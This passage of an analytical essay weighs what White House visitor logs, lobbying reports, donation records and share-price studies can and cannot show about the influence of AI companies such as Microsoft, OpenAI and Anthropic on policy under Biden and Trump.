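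Elon Musk was also in the West Wing during those two months, and in his case a White House official told Fortune that the subject was AI. If timing is evidence of influence, Musk's visit is better evidence than any of Smith's, yet it would be odd to conclude that Musk shaped the order.

Microsoft's praise is also weak evidence, because a company has good reason to welcome an order it is subject to, whether or not it got what it wanted. A better test would check whether successive drafts of the order became closer to Microsoft's proposals after a visit. The visitor logs could supply only the dates of the visits for this comparison.

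Meta joined the voluntary safety commitments that the White House announced in July 2023, although Mark Zuckerberg had no entries in the visitor logs. A company could therefore take part in AI policy without visits by its chief executive. However, Meta could have sent other people, and signing the commitments does not show that it helped write them.

### Who asked for the meetings

Officials may also have invited Smith. In *The President Will See Whom Now*, Miller (2022) surveyed more than 700 lobbyists and asked those who had attended meetings at the Obama White House who usually initiated them.

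| Who initiated the meetings | Share of lobbyists |
|---|---|
| Always or usually their own organization | 45.9% |
| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | 37.1% |
| Usually or always the White House | 17.0% |

Miller adds the last two groups together and stresses that 54.1% of the lobbyists said the White House led or shared the initiative. That share is large enough to make it unsafe to assume that a company requested a visit. But nearly half of the lobbyists said their own side usually asked, and few said the White House usually did.

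The figures may not apply well to the heads of AI companies, who are much more sought after than the average lobbyist. For example, the White House chose the companies for the May 2023 meeting. Over 90% of the lobbyists said their organization usually or always accepted an invitation.

According to Miller, presidents arrange these meetings because companies have money, expertise and lobbyists that can help pass a law or defend a policy. The July 2023 commitments fit this account well, since the White House needed companies to sign them. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2017) suggests less strategic reasons for inviting executives, such as sharing in their prestige or rewarding loyal supporters.

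Officials can also change what companies do. In July 2026, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He did not say what they were. A log of those talks would not show which side had changed the other's plans.

### Evidence from share prices

The best statistical evidence that White House visits benefit companies comes from *All the president's friends* (Brown and Huang, 2020). Brown and Huang matched names in Obama's visitor logs with top executives of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, and found 2,401 meetings from 2009 to 2015. A 2017 version of the study reportedly left out visits for the president's advisory boards and follow-up visits (ProMarket), as well as large meetings (International Business Times).

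They then measured each company's abnormal return, which is the return on its shares minus the return expected from the market's overall movement. If the expected return is 1% and the shares gain 1.4%, the abnormal return is 0.4%. The 12-day figures below cover the period from one day before a meeting to ten days after it.

| Companies | Period | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| All with meetings | 12 days around a meeting | 0.38% |
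| Those that gave more to Obama's campaign than to his opponent's | 12 days around a meeting | 0.51% |
| Others with meetings | 12 days around a meeting | 0.27% |
| Those with access to Obama's White House, compared with similar companies | 3 days after Trump's election in 2016 | about −0.70% |

A rise in a company's share price after a meeting does not prove that the meeting caused it. Executives might visit when their companies are already doing well, or when good news is on the way. In the 2017 version, Brown and Huang found no significant returns around canceled visits, as they explain in a Cato Institute brief. They also found that shares rose around the release of the logs, especially for visits the press had not reported. Investors apparently saw the meetings as good news.

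Brown and Huang's strongest causal evidence comes from the 2016 election. Companies did not choose when it happened, and most people expected Hillary Clinton to win, so Trump's victory suddenly made access to Obama's circle much less valuable. They compared companies with and without access, adjusting for donations, lobbying and government contracts.

But companies that visited Obama may also have stood to gain from Democratic policies, so their shares could have fallen after the election even if the meetings had been worthless. Liu and Stanfield try to avoid this problem by studying close presidential primaries, where both candidates belong to the same party. Companies whose directors had personal ties to the winner gained about 1% in value relative to companies with ties to the same party but not to the winner. Under Presidents Bush and Obama, regulators were also 17% less likely to challenge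 mergers by companies with ties to the president. This is better evidence that connections matter, but the ties came from shared clubs, charities, boards and jobs, which a visitor log would not show.

Brown and Huang also found that companies with access won more government contracts after the meetings, relative to similar companies that had no meetings. In the 2017 version of the paper, the extra profit from these contracts accounted for only about 11% of the average rise in share price. Their evidence for regulatory relief was the tone of news articles about regulation. In the year after a visit, companies with access gained an average of 0.036 positive articles, or about one for every 28 companies.

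Both results could occur even if no executive changed a policy. The Cato brief points out that access can be valuable because a company learns what the government is planning. An AI company that heard about the reporting rules in advance could prepare for them, and its shares might rise, even if the order stayed the same.

This method requires publicly traded shares, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had under Biden. Microsoft did, but 30 visits are far too few. If its shares moved about 1% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, those movements would typically add up to about 3.5% over 12 days. Averaging 30 visits would reduce that noise only to about 0.6%, which is still larger than the 0.38% effect that Brown and Huang could detect because they had 2,401 meetings.

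There seems to be no similar study of Biden's visitor logs. An index of works that cite *All the President's Friends* includes research on visits to European commissioners and on Chinese leaders' tours, but none of the titles mentions Biden's logs.

### Marc Andreessen's meetings

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has made a much more specific claim about what Biden officials said on AI. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he met officials in May 2024, found the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and cited them as a key reason for endorsing Trump.

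Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that AI startups were "not going to be allowed to exist", according to the campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026). He said officials had warned his team against funding them, because the government planned to limit AI to a handful of large companies under its control. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* reports that he told the podcaster Joe Rogan much the same.

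A log entry could confirm that Andreessen was in the White House complex on a certain day, but not that an official said any of this. A missing entry would not refute him either. On a podcast in July 2024, he and his partner Ben Horowitz said they had met Jeff Zients, Jake Sullivan and Gina Raimondo, though not Biden, according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. If they met Raimondo at the Commerce Department, the logs would not include that meeting.

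The May entries were public before Andreessen spoke to Weiss in December, so a reporter could have searched them for the visit by then. No one appears to have published the results of such a search. TechCrunch noted that it was unclear whom Andreessen had met and how the others remembered the conversation.

The July podcast is more useful than the logs for judging what officials said. In it, Horowitz complained that the White House thought startups would not be important and that only a few companies would be able to build big models. That was a common prediction about the market in 2024, because training large models cost so much. Andreessen later described a plan by officials to keep startups out. Officials may have said both things, or Andreessen may have mistaken a prediction for a threat. The two men may also have been describing different meetings.

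David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed Andreessen's account in March 2026, but his endorsement does little to corroborate it because he is a political opponent of the officials involved. When Weiss asked whether large AI companies wanted rules that would hold back smaller rivals, Altman said he wanted regulation only of "new and untested" work at the frontier, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, and Andreessen, who invests in startups, had an interest in saying the opposite.

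### Lobbying, donation and hiring records

Other public records fill some of the gaps in the visitor logs, but none of them describes what people said at a meeting.

| Record | What it names | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor logs | Visitor, visitee, date, building | Employer, subject |
| Lobbying reports | Client, spending, issues, government bodies, lobbyists | Individual officials, dates of meetings |
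| Donation records | Donor, recipient, amount, date | What the donor wanted |
| Reports of officials' later jobs | Official, new employer | Whether the prospect of a job affected decisions |

Lobbying reports are the most useful addition to visitor logs because they show what the lobbying was about, but they can leave out executives who took part. Miller's *Supplemental Information for “The President Will See Whom Now?”* explains that the law counts people as lobbyists only if they contact more than one covered official and lobbying takes up at least 20% of their time working for a client. Few chief executives would reach 20%, so OpenAI could report that it lobbied the White House on AI without naming Altman, even if he was the one who went.

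Reporters and researchers have combined visitor logs with lobbying records before. In 2012 the Washington Post matched Obama's logs with lobbying registrations and built a public search engine, according to The Fiscal Times. Miller matched more than seven million entries from the Clinton and Obama years.

Matching lobbyists to the visitor logs by name is imperfect. Miller compared the results with survey answers for 406 organizations, and the two agreed on whether there had been any visit in 70% of cases. In another 25%, the logs showed a visit but the lobbyist reported none. Miller finds this reassuring, because lobbyists who wanted to look important would have reported visits that weren't in the logs. But the same mismatch would occur if the visitor was someone else with the lobbyist's name, or if the lobbyist visited on behalf of another client.

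Miller also found that an organization that had made no campaign contributions in the previous two years had a 29% chance of visiting the Obama White House in a given quarter, compared with 44% for one that had given $337,000. Since organizations that gave nothing still visited regularly, Smith's $50,000 donation in August 2023 is poor evidence of why he visited the White House in September.

Former jobs may be better evidence of influence than visits. Sullivan served on a Microsoft advisory council from 2017 to 2020 and advised Smith on policy, according to financial disclosures that the Daily Caller News Foundation cites. He and Smith already knew each other when they met at the White House in February 2023, so Smith may not have needed a visit to get Sullivan's attention.

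Hiring can also bring a group's ideas into government without any meeting with a company. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses FOIA documents to trace how Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser, hired Ben Buchanan to work on AI policy. Both came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to the article, Matheny and his hires had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff pushed for policies Anthropic supported. This shows a connection, but people who study AI safety could favor the same policies without acting for Anthropic.

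Sacks said that Biden's AI staff later went to work for Anthropic. The jobs might have been rewards for favorable decisions, or Anthropic might have wanted people who understood AI policy. Knowing when the jobs were offered would help distinguish these explanations, but visitor logs don't record job offers.

### Since January 2025

The Trump White House has withheld its visitor logs since January 2025, as it did in Trump's first term. In 2017 Financial Advisor observed that without the logs, it was impossible to thoroughly study Trump's visitors and their companies' share prices. A thorough study of AI executives' visits is impossible now for the same reason.

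Individual meetings still become public. *White House chief of staff meets with Anthropic CEO*, a wire story carried by AM 920 The Answer, reported that Dario Amodei met the chief of staff in April 2026 to discuss Anthropic's Mythos model. An unnamed official talked about the meeting in advance, and the White House and Anthropic issued statements afterward. The White House called the meeting productive and said the two sides had discussed working together and balancing innovation with safety. Press reports and official statements also disclosed a meeting in September. In June, *The Great A.I. PAC Crackup* (Krietzberg, 2026) reported that Altman was in Washington to meet White House officials and members of both parties in Congress.

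These reports contain more detail about the subject of a meeting than a log entry would, but they are too selective for a systematic count because they cover only meetings that someone announced or leaked, or that a reporter discovered. If Amodei has fewer reported meetings under Trump than log entries under Biden, he may have had less access, or the White House may just have disclosed less.

Published logs would also miss phone calls, which may be the most important form of access under Trump. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports, citing current and former aides, that top White House officials regularly call Andreessen's firm before anyone else outside government when they consider moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans. They speak to Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist in Washington.
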